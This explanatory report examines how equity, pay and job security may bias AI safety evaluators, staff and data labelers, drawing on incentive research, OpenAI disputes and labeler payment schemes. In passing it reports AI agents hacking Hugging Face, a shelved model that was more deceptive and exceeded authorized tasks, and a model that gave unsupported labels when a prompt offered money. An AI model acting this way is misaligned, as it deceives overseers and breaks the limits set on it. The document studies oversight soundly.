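Rewards for whistleblowers might offset the effect of pay on judgement. In a laboratory experiment, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, found that money made people more likely to report lawbreaking that helped a company at the public's expense, and did little to weaken their other motives for reporting it. Rose, Brink and Norman (2018), in *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions*, found that restricted stock, compared with stock that managers could sell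 freely, could make them more likely to blow the whistle when large rewards were available but less likely when there were none.

Since 2011, the SEC has been able to pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects from companies that break securities law. A $20 million penalty would earn the whistleblower at least $2 million, five times what an evaluator with $10 million in stock would lose if the price fell 4%. But an evaluator who reports a dangerous model gets nothing from this program unless her employer has also broken securities law, for example by misleading investors about the danger.

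### Reputation as a restraint

A checker's approval is worth paying for only if people trust it, so a rating agency or an audit firm has a financial reason to be honest. The accurate analysts in Kempf's study got better jobs, and Moody's promoted people partly for accuracy. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. They think reputation works better in markets with a few large audit firms, but doubt that it is enough without a regulator.

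Reputation restrains a checker only if the people who rely on her can tell when she is wrong. Herpfer and Maturana found that banks charged more for the loans they made when the rating agency had a conflict of interest, and were more likely to sell those loans to other investors. Those investors took much less account of the conflict. An agency can therefore keep doing business with others after experts stop trusting it.

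Analysts at Moody's built up a record because each rated many securities, and a separate team later corrected the ratings. An AI evaluator may assess only a few major models a year, so her record would grow much more slowly. An AI company could have a separate team review each safety report after the model had been in use for six months. Over several years, these reviews would show which evaluators had tended to be too optimistic or too alarmed.

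### How closely these checkers resemble AI overseers

The table ranks the main research by how well it shows that incentives *caused* a change in judgement, with the strongest first.

| Research | Basis for the comparison | Closest AI overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Duflo and colleagues | Random assignment of real factories, with independent measurements | Outside evaluator whom the AI company chooses and pays |
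| Moore and colleagues | Random assignment, with invented cases and small sums | In-house evaluator who works closely with the product team |
| Magilke and colleagues | Random assignment in a laboratory market | Director with shares |
| Jiang and colleagues | The same bonds before and after one agency changed who paid | Outside testing firm that depends on developers' fees |
| Kempf | The same analysts as their chances of a bank job changed | Outside evaluator who may later join an AI company |
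| Cornaggia and colleagues | Departing analysts' ratings against those of other agencies | Outside evaluator about to join a company she has tested |
| Kisgen and colleagues | Analysts who won promotion against those who did not | In-house evaluator hoping for promotion |
| Call and colleagues | Misreporting companies with and without whistleblowers | Engineer or safety researcher with equity |

The laboratory experiments are stronger evidence than the historical comparisons because participants were randomly assigned their incentives. But they are a worse guide to the size of the effect in a real job, where people have careers and large sums at stake.

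The best evidence is about a conflict that Scholl's proposal wouldn't address. Wanting to be hired again was enough to bias Gujarat's auditors, even without shares. The research by Call and colleagues most closely resembles an AI company where many employees own shares, but it is the weakest in the table. An in-house evaluator is harder to match to the research. Like a bank's risk officer, she works for the business she checks, so she may want promotion and feel loyal to her colleagues as well as own shares.

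None of these researchers randomly assigned shares to professional checkers in their real jobs. An AI company could run a smaller test with the evaluators it already has, if some are paid in shares and some in cash. It could show them all the same ambiguous test results, telling half of each group that the results came from the company's next model and the other half that they came from a rival's. If the evaluators paid in shares were much more lenient toward their own company's model than those paid in cash, that would be evidence for paying evaluators in cash. If both groups were equally lenient toward it, loyalty would be a more likely cause than shares.

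## What happened at AI companies when safety concerns threatened share value

Such a test would need a company's cooperation, so people who argue about overseers' pay usually point to a few public disputes instead, most of them at OpenAI. Reporters and lawyers have uncovered an unusual amount about the money involved, but less about how much it influenced anyone.

### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

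OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, though not over a dangerous model. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later testified that they were responding to "a pattern of behavior" related to his honesty, candor and resistance to their oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and fellow director, had written a memo describing a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman testified that he believed he was honest and trustworthy.

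The dispute over Altman's firing from OpenAI was about oversight and only indirectly about safety. It matters here because the outside directors who voted to fire him had no equity in the company, while the staff who got him back generally did.

Many of those staff were about to sell some of their shares. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was leading a tender offer that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the sale was in its final stages and might have closed the next month. Within hours of the firing, Thrive paused its investment and suggested that the deal would go through only if Altman returned, according to a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation excerpted on Readwise.

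The investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more. OpenAI had just under 800 employees, so if they had sold all of that stock in equal amounts, each would have received about $1.3 million. The real amounts must have varied widely, and some of the stock belonged to other investors. According to Business Insider's reporting, as summarized by Best of AI, a typical package was a base salary of $300,000 or more plus $2 million of equity over four years, so an employee with that package earned more each year from equity than from salary.

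If most of the staff had left, these employees' equity might have become worthless, a greater loss than a 4% or 20% fall in the share price.

Fortune (2023) reported that some 700 employees, nearly 90% of the company, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman got his job back late on 21 November, and Toner and another outside director, Tasha McCauley, lost their board seats. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the share sale was soon going ahead again.

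Some staff later suggested that money had mattered. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) reports that employees disliked the idea of joining Microsoft partly because they might lose money. A former employee called the threat to move there a bluff, according to Wccftech. Microsoft had verbally agreed to match the employees' pay, but some doubted that it would.

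In their letter, the employees gave other reasons, complaining that the board had offered no specific examples of what Altman had done wrong and had negotiated in bad faith. Employees without shares could have made the same complaints, and would also have worried about their jobs. Some people who hesitated to sign received calls from colleagues pleading with them to do so.

Sutskever's case shows how hard it is to separate the motives. He helped remove Altman, then signed the letter asking for his return. He testified that he signed it to keep the company from being destroyed. Someone who cared only about OpenAI's mission or only about the shares might have signed for that reason. Altman worked hard to get his job back even though he had no equity to protect.

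Comparing employees with and without equity might help, but almost everyone at OpenAI had equity and almost everyone signed. A researcher with the company's records could check whether those with the most stock to sell signed first. But that group would probably include many early hires, who had also known Altman the longest.

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion by the spring of 2026, about ten times the 2023 figure, so employees who kept their stock did very well after Altman's return. They couldn't have known this when they signed the letter calling for him to be reinstated, so the gain doesn't show why they signed.

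Thrive's condition is the strongest evidence that equity mattered. Share ownership usually gives staff a general interest in the company's success, but here investors tied a large, imminent payment to one decision about who should run the company. Employees paid only in cash would have had no such payment to lose, although they would still have had jobs, friends and a leader they liked at stake.

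### Exit agreements that put vested equity at risk

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company, and that those who refused risked losing vested equity, which they had already earned. The agreements also barred signers from mentioning the restriction.

In two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days. When one former employee asked for another week to review them, a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within the seven days. Another representative told a different departing employee that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity", adding that this was true for everyone. A week is little time to find a lawyer and decide whether to give up what could be millions of dollars.

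This threat could cost an employee much more than a fall in the share price. The evaluator in the earlier example, who had $2 million in shares, faced an expected loss of $120,000 from warning about a model. If she left OpenAI and refused to sign, she might lose all $2 million. Even if she thought there was only a 10% chance that the company would carry out the threat, her expected loss would be $200,000.

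Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems became more powerful. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left, which put his vested equity at risk. By his own account, that equity was worth about $1.7 million, which was most of what he owned.

After the reports appeared, OpenAI dropped the threat and released former staff from their promises not to criticize it. Altman said he hadn't known about the terms and was embarrassed by them. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company had never taken away anyone's vested equity and never would. Kokotajlo therefore didn't lose the money by refusing, but he couldn't have counted on that at the time.

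Most people who left OpenAI had signed a promise not to criticize it. Many probably had no wish to criticize it in public and gave up very little by signing, so a signature doesn't show that someone was hiding something. Companies in other industries also ask for such promises, often in return for severance pay, but OpenAI threatened to take back what people had already earned.

If the agreements had silenced many people, criticism should have increased once OpenAI withdrew them. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies did publish an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking for the freedom to raise concerns publicly. But the scandal had also drawn attention to the subject, and several prominent safety researchers had just left OpenAI. Any of these changes could have encouraged people to speak.

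The exit agreements are the clearest case of equity being used against criticism, because they put the connection in writing and didn't depend on unconscious bias. The company's power over shares it had already paid staff was a bigger problem than staff owning shares. Paying staff in cash would remove most of that power, since an employer can't easily take back money already in someone's bank account. If an employer can cancel earned pay for legitimate reasons, such as misconduct, it may also be able to abuse that power.

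### Greg Brockman's finances and the Musk trial

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, had broken a promise to keep it a charity and had enriched themselves. He asked the court to remove both men from the leadership and to award $150 billion in damages to charity. The case came to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026.

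Under questioning, Brockman disclosed his stake of almost $30 billion and several other interests. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026) reports that in 2017 Altman gave him a share then worth $10 million in the Altman family office, a private firm that manages Altman's money. That year, Brockman, Musk and others were discussing whether to turn OpenAI into a for-profit company to afford more computing power.

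Musk learned of the gift at the time. Altman had mentioned it to Jared Birchall, who ran Musk's family office, and Birchall warned in an email that Brockman would have "a greater allegiance to Sam" as a result. Musk forwarded the email to Brockman with two question marks. At the trial, when a lawyer asked Brockman whether he was loyal to Altman, he replied, "I don't know I would say it quite like that."

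Brockman chaired OpenAI's board until the day it fired Altman, so his duties included overseeing a man who had given him a valuable asset. OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit in 2017 and had no shares, so a rule against owning its equity would not have covered the gift. To catch such conflicts, a company would have to ask its overseers about money they receive from the people they oversee, as well as about shares they own.

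Executives' stakes in suppliers can create conflicts too. Brockman owned shares in Cerebras, a chip company, while OpenAI was considering buying the company, and OpenAI has since said it will spend a significant amount on Cerebras chips. He also had a stake in Helion, a fusion company in which Altman had invested hundreds of millions of dollars. Altman left Helion's board in March 2026 because Helion and OpenAI were looking to work together.

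Musk's lawyers emphasized Brockman's private journal. In September 2017, while negotiating with Musk over control of OpenAI, Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also wrote that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics", according to Fortune (2026). One of Musk's lawyers asked why Brockman hadn't since donated most of his fortune to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

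Brockman's journal shows that he thought about getting rich, but not that he would have accepted Musk's terms if there had been no money in refusing. He listed both the economics and the freedom to choose, and wanting either would have led him to refuse. Altman testified that he had also opposed Musk's bid for control, because he didn't think any one person should control artificial general intelligence, the better-than-human AI that OpenAI hoped to build.

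Musk also had a large conflict of interest because he had founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. OpenAI argued that he was suing partly to help xAI. The documents are still genuine, but his conflict of interest explains why his lawyers chose those passages.

On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury's role was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed his claims (AP, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*), so the court never decided whether money had corrupted anyone. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). The judge suggested that he would struggle to win an appeal, because his deadline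 for suing was a question of fact and there was plenty of evidence for the jury's answer.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly warned that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post got more than 115 million views within days. He had worked at the company for four months and told Mills that staff stock only began to vest after six, so he left with none.

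Coxon hasn't said how much he gave up. If he had a $4 million grant that vested evenly over four years, two more months at work would have brought him about $167,000. He would still have forfeited the remaining unvested shares if he had left in November, so $167,000 is the best measure of what leaving in September instead cost him.

He clearly wasn't trying to raise the value of Anthropic shares that he no longer expected to get. However, he still had equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before, and a warning that hurt only Anthropic could have made that equity more valuable. His warning was about the whole industry, so it is hard to see how he could have expected to profit from it. The OpenAI equity may also have made it easier to give up the Anthropic grant, as an employee with no other savings might have waited the two months.

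Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that companies under pressure to race would later have to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China could help people justify pressing ahead.

His resignation is therefore a weak test of the case for cash pay, because he didn't have to choose between reporting a flaw he had found and protecting his shares. It showed that unvested equity won't keep everyone in a job, which nobody seriously disputes. Mills notes that other researchers have resigned over safety after years of work, presumably once their stock had vested. It would be useful to know how many of them had wanted to leave sooner.

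### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

About three weeks later, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang of its safety team. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the hack. OpenAI had also asked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to carry out an independent audit, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

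OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken "the trust essential to our work". It later described a pattern of misconduct that included several violations but gave no details, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. In a public reply to the researchers, OpenAI said it had acted after a thorough investigation, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

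In a joint letter on 8 October, the researchers denied leaking concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its latest Astra model and denied doing anything improper in their dealings with METR. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, in person and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and that the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked.

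Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak's job may have required him to talk to METR, and he may still have told it something that company rules didn't allow. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company has good reason to protect because it could help an attacker. But OpenAI has published no evidence that would let outsiders judge whether dismissal was a fair response.

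The three researchers probably couldn't rely on whistleblower law. Charlie Bullock, a policy specialist at the think tank LawAI, said California protects staff who report concerns to the government or within their company, but not those who take them to private groups or the press. He thought the law probably shouldn't protect such disclosures, but reserved judgement on whether OpenAI had been right to fire the researchers.

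Neither side has said how much equity the researchers had, and nothing public suggests that concern for the share price influenced OpenAI's decision. The case is more relevant to the fear of dismissal, which paying staff in cash instead of equity doesn't remove. In the earlier example, a five-point rise in an evaluator's chance of dismissal meant an expected loss of $42,500. If news of the dismissals led her to expect a 15-point rise instead, the expected loss would be $127,500, slightly more than the $120,000 she stood to lose from a lower share price.

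The researchers wrote that current employees had become "afraid to speak" and that OpenAI might use the dismissals as a reason to give auditors less access. If their colleagues have drawn the same conclusion, they will be less willing to raise warnings, even if OpenAI had good grounds to fire all three.

### A shelved model and a president who backed down

AI companies sometimes accept a commercial loss for safety. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model fell short of OpenAI's alignment standards (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

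The people who made that decision had a lot of money at stake. OpenAI has no public share price, but if shelving the model had lowered the company's value by 4%, Brockman's stake would have fallen by about $1.2 billion. Other leaders and staff, except Altman, would also have lost money. OpenAI shelved the model anyway, so equity doesn't always stop people from acting on bad test results.

But shelving the model may have been good for shareholders. Businesses don't want to pay for a model that deceives them or acts without their authorization. OpenAI was also in trouble over its agents' behavior. By early October it had warned more than 100 organizations about misaligned activity by its agents, California's attorney general had issued it a subpoena, and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an investigation. Another scandal could easily have cost more than giving up one release, especially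 with a stock market listing planned for 2027.

An evaluator with shares would therefore have had a financial reason to report these flaws. Owning shares discourages evaluators from giving warnings most when the danger is mainly to strangers, and the GPT-6.1 Astra decision doesn't show whether OpenAI would have shelved a model with that kind of danger.

Staff with equity have also stood up to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and one of its richest shareholders. In June 2026, the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed employees a preview of a blog post about its views on AI policy and politics. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, uses internal messages to describe how employees got Brockman to give way.

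These employees opposed a man with almost $30 billion in stock, so owning shares evidently hadn't made them obedient. But opposing him over politics probably required little sacrifice, since nobody had asked them to delay a product or give up a share sale. Both this effort and the 2023 campaign to bring Altman back succeeded because OpenAI would have found it very hard to replace a large part of its staff at once. Employees can use that power to protect safety if they want to, but in 2023 they used it to defeat the board that was meant to oversee their chief executive.

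### Why these cases can't measure the effect of pay

The public rarely hears about employees who see safety problems and stay silent. Suppose five employees of an AI company resign and warn about its models. The news coverage would look the same whether five others had seen serious problems and kept quiet or 95 had. OpenAI's exit agreements made silence even harder to detect, because those who signed also promised not to reveal why they were silent.

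People who give up equity to speak out also differ from those who don't. If 100 employees have a serious concern, ten might care so little about money that they would speak whatever it cost them. Another 60 might speak if they were paid in cash but stay quiet to protect their shares, and the last 30 might never speak. If the company pays in shares, the public will see only the ten who spoke against their financial interests. It might conclude that equity makes no difference, although equity has silenced 60 people.

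Kokotajlo and Coxon may be like the ten. Both were willing to lose a lot of money, so we can't infer much from them about a colleague who has a mortgage and is less sure of the danger.

Other evidence makes money seem more influential than it was. Brockman's journal became public because somebody sued him. Most of the thousands of people who have helped turn a small organization into a large company have presumably wondered how rich it would make them, but their diaries have not become court evidence. Once a private remark about money is on record, people can easily treat it as the real reason for everything its author did.

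Financial motives are also hard to separate from belief and loyalty. Someone who joined OpenAI in its early years probably believed in the project more than most people did, and got more equity for joining when it was riskier. By 2023 she would have had a large stake, close friends at the company and years of trust in Altman. Any of these could have been enough to make her sign the letter.

A researcher might try to solve this by comparing employees who believed in the company equally but owned different amounts of stock. That could hide part of the effect, because owning stock may have helped create the belief. In the experiments by Moore and colleagues, people sincerely came to believe what suited their side.

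Vesting dates could provide a better comparison, as they did in the research on executives. Anthropic, where new staff receive their first stock after six months, could compare how many safety concerns employees raise in their fifth and sixth months with how many they raise in their seventh and eighth. A sudden increase after the vesting date would suggest that some had been afraid of losing their stock. Employees might also raise more concerns as they learn more about the models, but that should produce a gradual rise.

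Even this would measure only the fear of forfeiting shares. An employee whose stock has vested still wants the price to go up, and her judgement may be no less biased than it was before vesting.

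## How pay by the task affects data labelers and freelance red-teamers

Labelers and freelance red-teamers seldom own shares in the companies whose models they check, but they depend on a steady supply of tasks, which the assigning firm can often cut off without notice. A labeler who fears losing work if she disagrees with the other raters therefore also has a conflict of interest, though over hundreds of dollars rather than millions.

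### From a rating to a training signal

The second model that learns to predict labelers' choices is called a *reward model*. It gives every answer a score, and the developer adjusts those scores until they match the labelers' choices as closely as possible. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, give a widely used formula:

chance that a labeler prefers answer A to answer B = e^(A's score) ÷ (e^(A's score) + e^(B's score))

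If 80% of labelers prefer A, the reward model learns to score it about 1.39 points above B.

If the labelers get tired and choose at random in 30% of comparisons, the share of labels favoring A falls to 71% and the gap between the scores shrinks to 0.90. A still correctly scores higher.

Conformity can do more damage than carelessness. Suppose 60% of labelers prefer a cautious answer to a reckless one, but half of that group choose the reckless one because they expect to be outnumbered. Only 30% of the labels then favor the cautious answer, so the reward model learns to score the reckless one higher. The developer sees a 70% majority and has no reason to suspect a mistake.

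Developers usually can't catch labelers' errors by marking labels right or wrong, because people can reasonably prefer different answers. Developers also can't judge a labeler by the finished model, since it combines the work of many people.

### The work people still do

AI models now rate many outputs themselves. UltraFeedback, a public dataset of 64,000 prompts, uses ratings from GPT-4. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and found that people increasingly check labels a model has suggested. They are much more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the work needed to reject it.

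Pay by the task could make this worse. Suppose a labeler earns $1 for each label she checks. Confirming one takes her two minutes, while rejecting it and explaining why takes six. She earns $30 an hour if she confirms everything and $10 if she rejects everything.

Replacing a human labeler with a model doesn't necessarily stop incentives from distorting the labels, even though the model has no use for money and no job to lose. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna on passages that didn't contain enough information to identify a person's occupation, so the right label was "cannot determine". The model sometimes filled in the occupation from memory when it recognized a public figure. These unsupported labels rose from 17.0% to 29.3% when a single sentence in the prompt offered money for a definite answer, and to 25.7% when the sentence instead threatened to remove annotators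 for low accuracy.

People still do much of the work that is hard to check automatically. A computer can test whether a program runs, but not whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good. AI companies therefore pay professionals to write ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging other answers, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article in Chinese whose title means "their new job is teaching AI to replace them". It reports that about 30,000 professionals a week work through Mercor, which recruits them for AI developers. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* counted 3,988 open roles that stated an hourly rate.

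Someone who writes scoring criteria can influence more of a model's training than someone who compares pairs of answers, because the developer can use the same criteria to score thousands of outputs.

### Pay and contracts

Several companies can stand between a labeler and the developer whose model she rates. A former content marketer, whom the article calls Katya, answered an advertisement from a recruiter called Crossing Hurdles, which sent her to Mercor. An AI system interviewed her. Mercor then required a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer. Her managers never told her which company's model she was helping to train.

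Katya's project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor announced a few days later that it was over. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat. Mercor then offered her another project, with an introductory meeting on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she was due to sign the contract. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

Mercor ended Musen, a project for Meta that had employed about 5,000 labelers at its peak. It then offered workers a very similar project at $16 an hour instead of $21, a 24% pay cut, according to Futurism's *Short Changed*. These workers lost income although no one had accused them of bad work.

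Hourly rates vary widely. For law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, AITraining.jobs found a median advertised rate of $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters have offered civil rights lawyers $400 an hour. According to the newsletter Breaking Even This Week, DataAnnotation, a platform linked to Surge, pays $20 to $50 an hour for general work, and its workers complain most about being banned without explanation or appeal.

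Google hires raters through outside firms such as Hitachi's GlobalLogic. The Guardian's *How thousands of ‘overworked, underpaid’ humans train Google’s AI to seem smart* reports that GlobalLogic paid $16 to $21 an hour. In 2025, more than 200 contractors who worked on Google's AI, most of them at GlobalLogic, lost their jobs without warning. Goreja (2025) reports that many of them believed they lost their jobs because they had complained about pay and conditions. That is only an allegation, and the raters also suspected that Google was replacing them with AI they had helped to train.

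A developer can own part of the firm that supplies its labels. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for about $14.3 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Scale had also worked for Meta's competitors, so a Scale labeler might have been rating a rival's model for a firm Meta nearly half owned. The labeler's pay didn't depend on Meta's share price, but the managers who wrote the labeler's instructions worked for a company whose largest shareholder was also a large customer.

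Firms do need to remove some workers. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) quote a worker on Outlier, Scale's platform, who was surprised by how much bad work there was. The worker said that people who tried to cheat then complained when they lost their accounts. But an honest labeler can't easily avoid removal if she doesn't know the rules. Workers' earnings depend partly on each platform's "mysterious recipe of productivity metrics", as Josh Dzieza put it in a feature that Longreads excerpted.

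Even a small chance of removal can outweigh the pay for a single task. Suppose a labeler earns $21 an hour for 30 hours a week and would need ten weeks to find similar work. Removal would cost her $6,300. If calling an answer harmful raises her chance of removal by one percentage point, her expected loss is $63, compared with perhaps a dollar in pay for the label.

### When agreement decides who gets paid

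A labeling firm often has no correct answers to check its workers' labels against, so it compares the labels with each other. Under the simplest payment rule, called *output agreement*, the firm pays a labeler when her label matches another worker's label for the same item.

Suppose a labeler thinks an answer is harmful but expects only 30% of other raters to agree. The firm pays her $1 if her rating matches that of another rater chosen at random. On average, she would earn 30 cents for calling the answer harmful and 70 cents for calling it harmless. Over 100 such answers, she would earn $40 less by reporting her honest view.

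*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) explains that when there are two possible labels, this rule rewards honesty only if each rater expects most others to share her view. If our labeler expected 70% of raters to call the answer harmful, she would earn more by calling it harmful too, whatever she thought. The rule therefore works best on easy questions, where the firm needs it least. Raters could also collect the maximum payment without reading anything if they all agreed to give every answer the same label.

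*Peer Truth Serum* (2017) proves that no payment rule of this general kind can make honesty each rater's best choice regardless of what she believes about the other raters. A firm has to assume something about those beliefs or get information from somewhere else.

Firms can create the same pressure without paying for matches if they use workers' agreement with each other to decide who stays. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) describes a project that paid people to label Reddit posts as for or against Brexit, with eight people labeling each post. Some prolific workers were choosing labels without reading the posts. The researchers compared each worker with the majority of the other seven and discarded the work of anyone who matched it less than 25% of the time. They later restricted the tasks to a list of approved workers.

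That threshold is lenient enough to spare a careful worker who occasionally disagrees. But a labeler whose tasks all concern slurs against her own community might disagree regularly, because she sees harm that most others miss. A stricter threshold would remove more careless workers, along with more labelers like her.

Labelers can feel the pressure without knowing the threshold. Munir and colleagues found that workers in poorer countries, under the threat of non-payment, suppress their own views and guess "what the requester wants". They also cite research in which changing the raters on a panel changed 14% of decisions about whether a comment was toxic. If some raters hide their views, a developer may think it is measuring a broad range of opinion when it is mostly measuring raters' guesses about the developer's opinion.

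### Test questions with known answers

A firm can mix ordinary tasks with questions whose answers it already knows, often called *golden questions*. Labelers who don't know which questions are tests have a reason to answer all of them carefully.

Liu, Cai and colleagues tried this with 90 people, asking each to choose the safer of two answers in nine comparisons. Two of the nine were tests, and anyone who got both right received a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, the tests looked like the other questions. For the rest, each test included an instruction to choose a particular answer.

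| Type of test question | Accuracy on the other seven: passed both tests | Accuracy on the other seven: failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Looked like an ordinary question | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Told people which answer to choose | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The hidden tests were better at separating careful labelers from careless ones. Everyone in the experiment could earn the bonus, so we can't tell whether it made people more careful. The experiment does show that two questions can help a firm decide whose work to trust.

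A firm can use golden questions to reward honesty only where it is confident of the answer. Liu, Cai and colleagues used a reward model to help choose theirs, picking questions where it gave one answer a more than 99.99% chance of being the one people would prefer. A labeler can get all of these right and still go along with the majority on disputed cases. If the firm's answer key is wrong, the firm will penalize labelers who notice the error and answer correctly.

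Another method, which needs no answer key, is to show a labeler the same comparison twice and see whether she makes the same choice. Liu, Wang and colleagues propose a version of this for preference labels. A labeler choosing at random would contradict herself about half the time, while one with an unusual but firm opinion would not. However, a labeler who always picked the longer answer would also pass, because the method tests for consistency.

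The structure of a bonus matters as well as its size. If a labeler needs 80% accuracy to earn the bonus and the company checks much of her work, she can aim for just over 80% and save herself the extra effort. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that a bonus that rises steadily with measured quality works better. They measure how far each scheme falls short of an ideal one in which the company can observe quality perfectly. With *n* items checked, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* for the gradual bonus, but only to 1/√(*n* log *n*) for the pass-or-fail one. At these rates, checking 10,000 items instead of 100 would cut the gradual bonus's shortfall about a hundredfold and the pass-or-fail bonus's about fourteenfold.

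### Paying for surprising agreement

*Peer prediction* is a family of payment rules designed to reward honest answers when nobody knows the right one. One such rule, in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013), pays labelers for agreeing with each other and subtracts the agreement expected by chance.

In a simple version, the firm pays a labeler $1 if her label for an answer matches another rater's label for the same answer, and deducts $1 if it matches that rater's label for a different answer. Suppose raters call 10% of all answers harmful, but the labeler expects 30% of them to call this one harmful. The table shows her average pay in cents. The firm could add a fixed fee to prevent negative payments.

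| Payment rule and situation | If she says "harmful" | If she says "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement; 30% of others would say "harmful" | 30 | 70 |
| Agreement minus chance; 30% would say "harmful" | 30 − 10 = 20 | 70 − 90 = −20 |
| Agreement minus chance; 5% would say "harmful" | 5 − 10 = −5 | 95 − 90 = 5 |

Under the new rule, the rater in the second row earns more by answering honestly, even though most raters still disagree with her. The 30% who agree with her are more than the usual 10%. Raters who call everything harmless gain nothing, because their answers match other raters' answers as often on different questions as on the same one.

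The last row shows a problem for AI safety. A chemist might recognize a dangerous instruction that 95% of raters would miss. Under the rule, she would earn more by calling the answer harmless, because raters call it harmful less often than they do the average answer. Peer prediction can reward a minority view when more raters than usual hold it, but it can't reward knowledge that almost no other rater has. For such questions, a firm would do better to have another chemist check her label.

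Labelers can also copy their answers from a shared source, such as a chatbot. Two labelers who copy the same chatbot will agree more often than chance without reading anything. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, suggest that the firm ask a chatbot the same questions, group the questions by its answers, and measure labelers' agreement within each group. Copying the chatbot then earns little, because the firm pays only for agreement that the chatbot's answers don't explain.

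Researchers tested the new rule on 10,461 comparisons of AI answers, replacing some of the real labelers with simulated cheats who copied GPT-4, answered at random or usually gave the most common label. They measured how often a real labeler would score higher than a cheat if one of each were picked at random. The figure was 65% for plain agreement, not far above the 50% expected by chance, and 85% for the new rule. Some real labelers still scored below the average cheat, so a firm that removed people on this score alone would lose honest workers. The experiment tested only whether the rule could find cheats, not how real people would respond if their pay depended on it.

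Earlier evidence on that question is discouraging. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an online experiment from 2014 in which people paid by an older form of peer prediction learned to coordinate on false answers that paid better. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) notes that participants were more truthful under fixed pay. Telling the truth took no extra effort in that experiment, so participants on fixed pay had little reason to lie, but labelers who have to read two long answers have more reason to cut corners.

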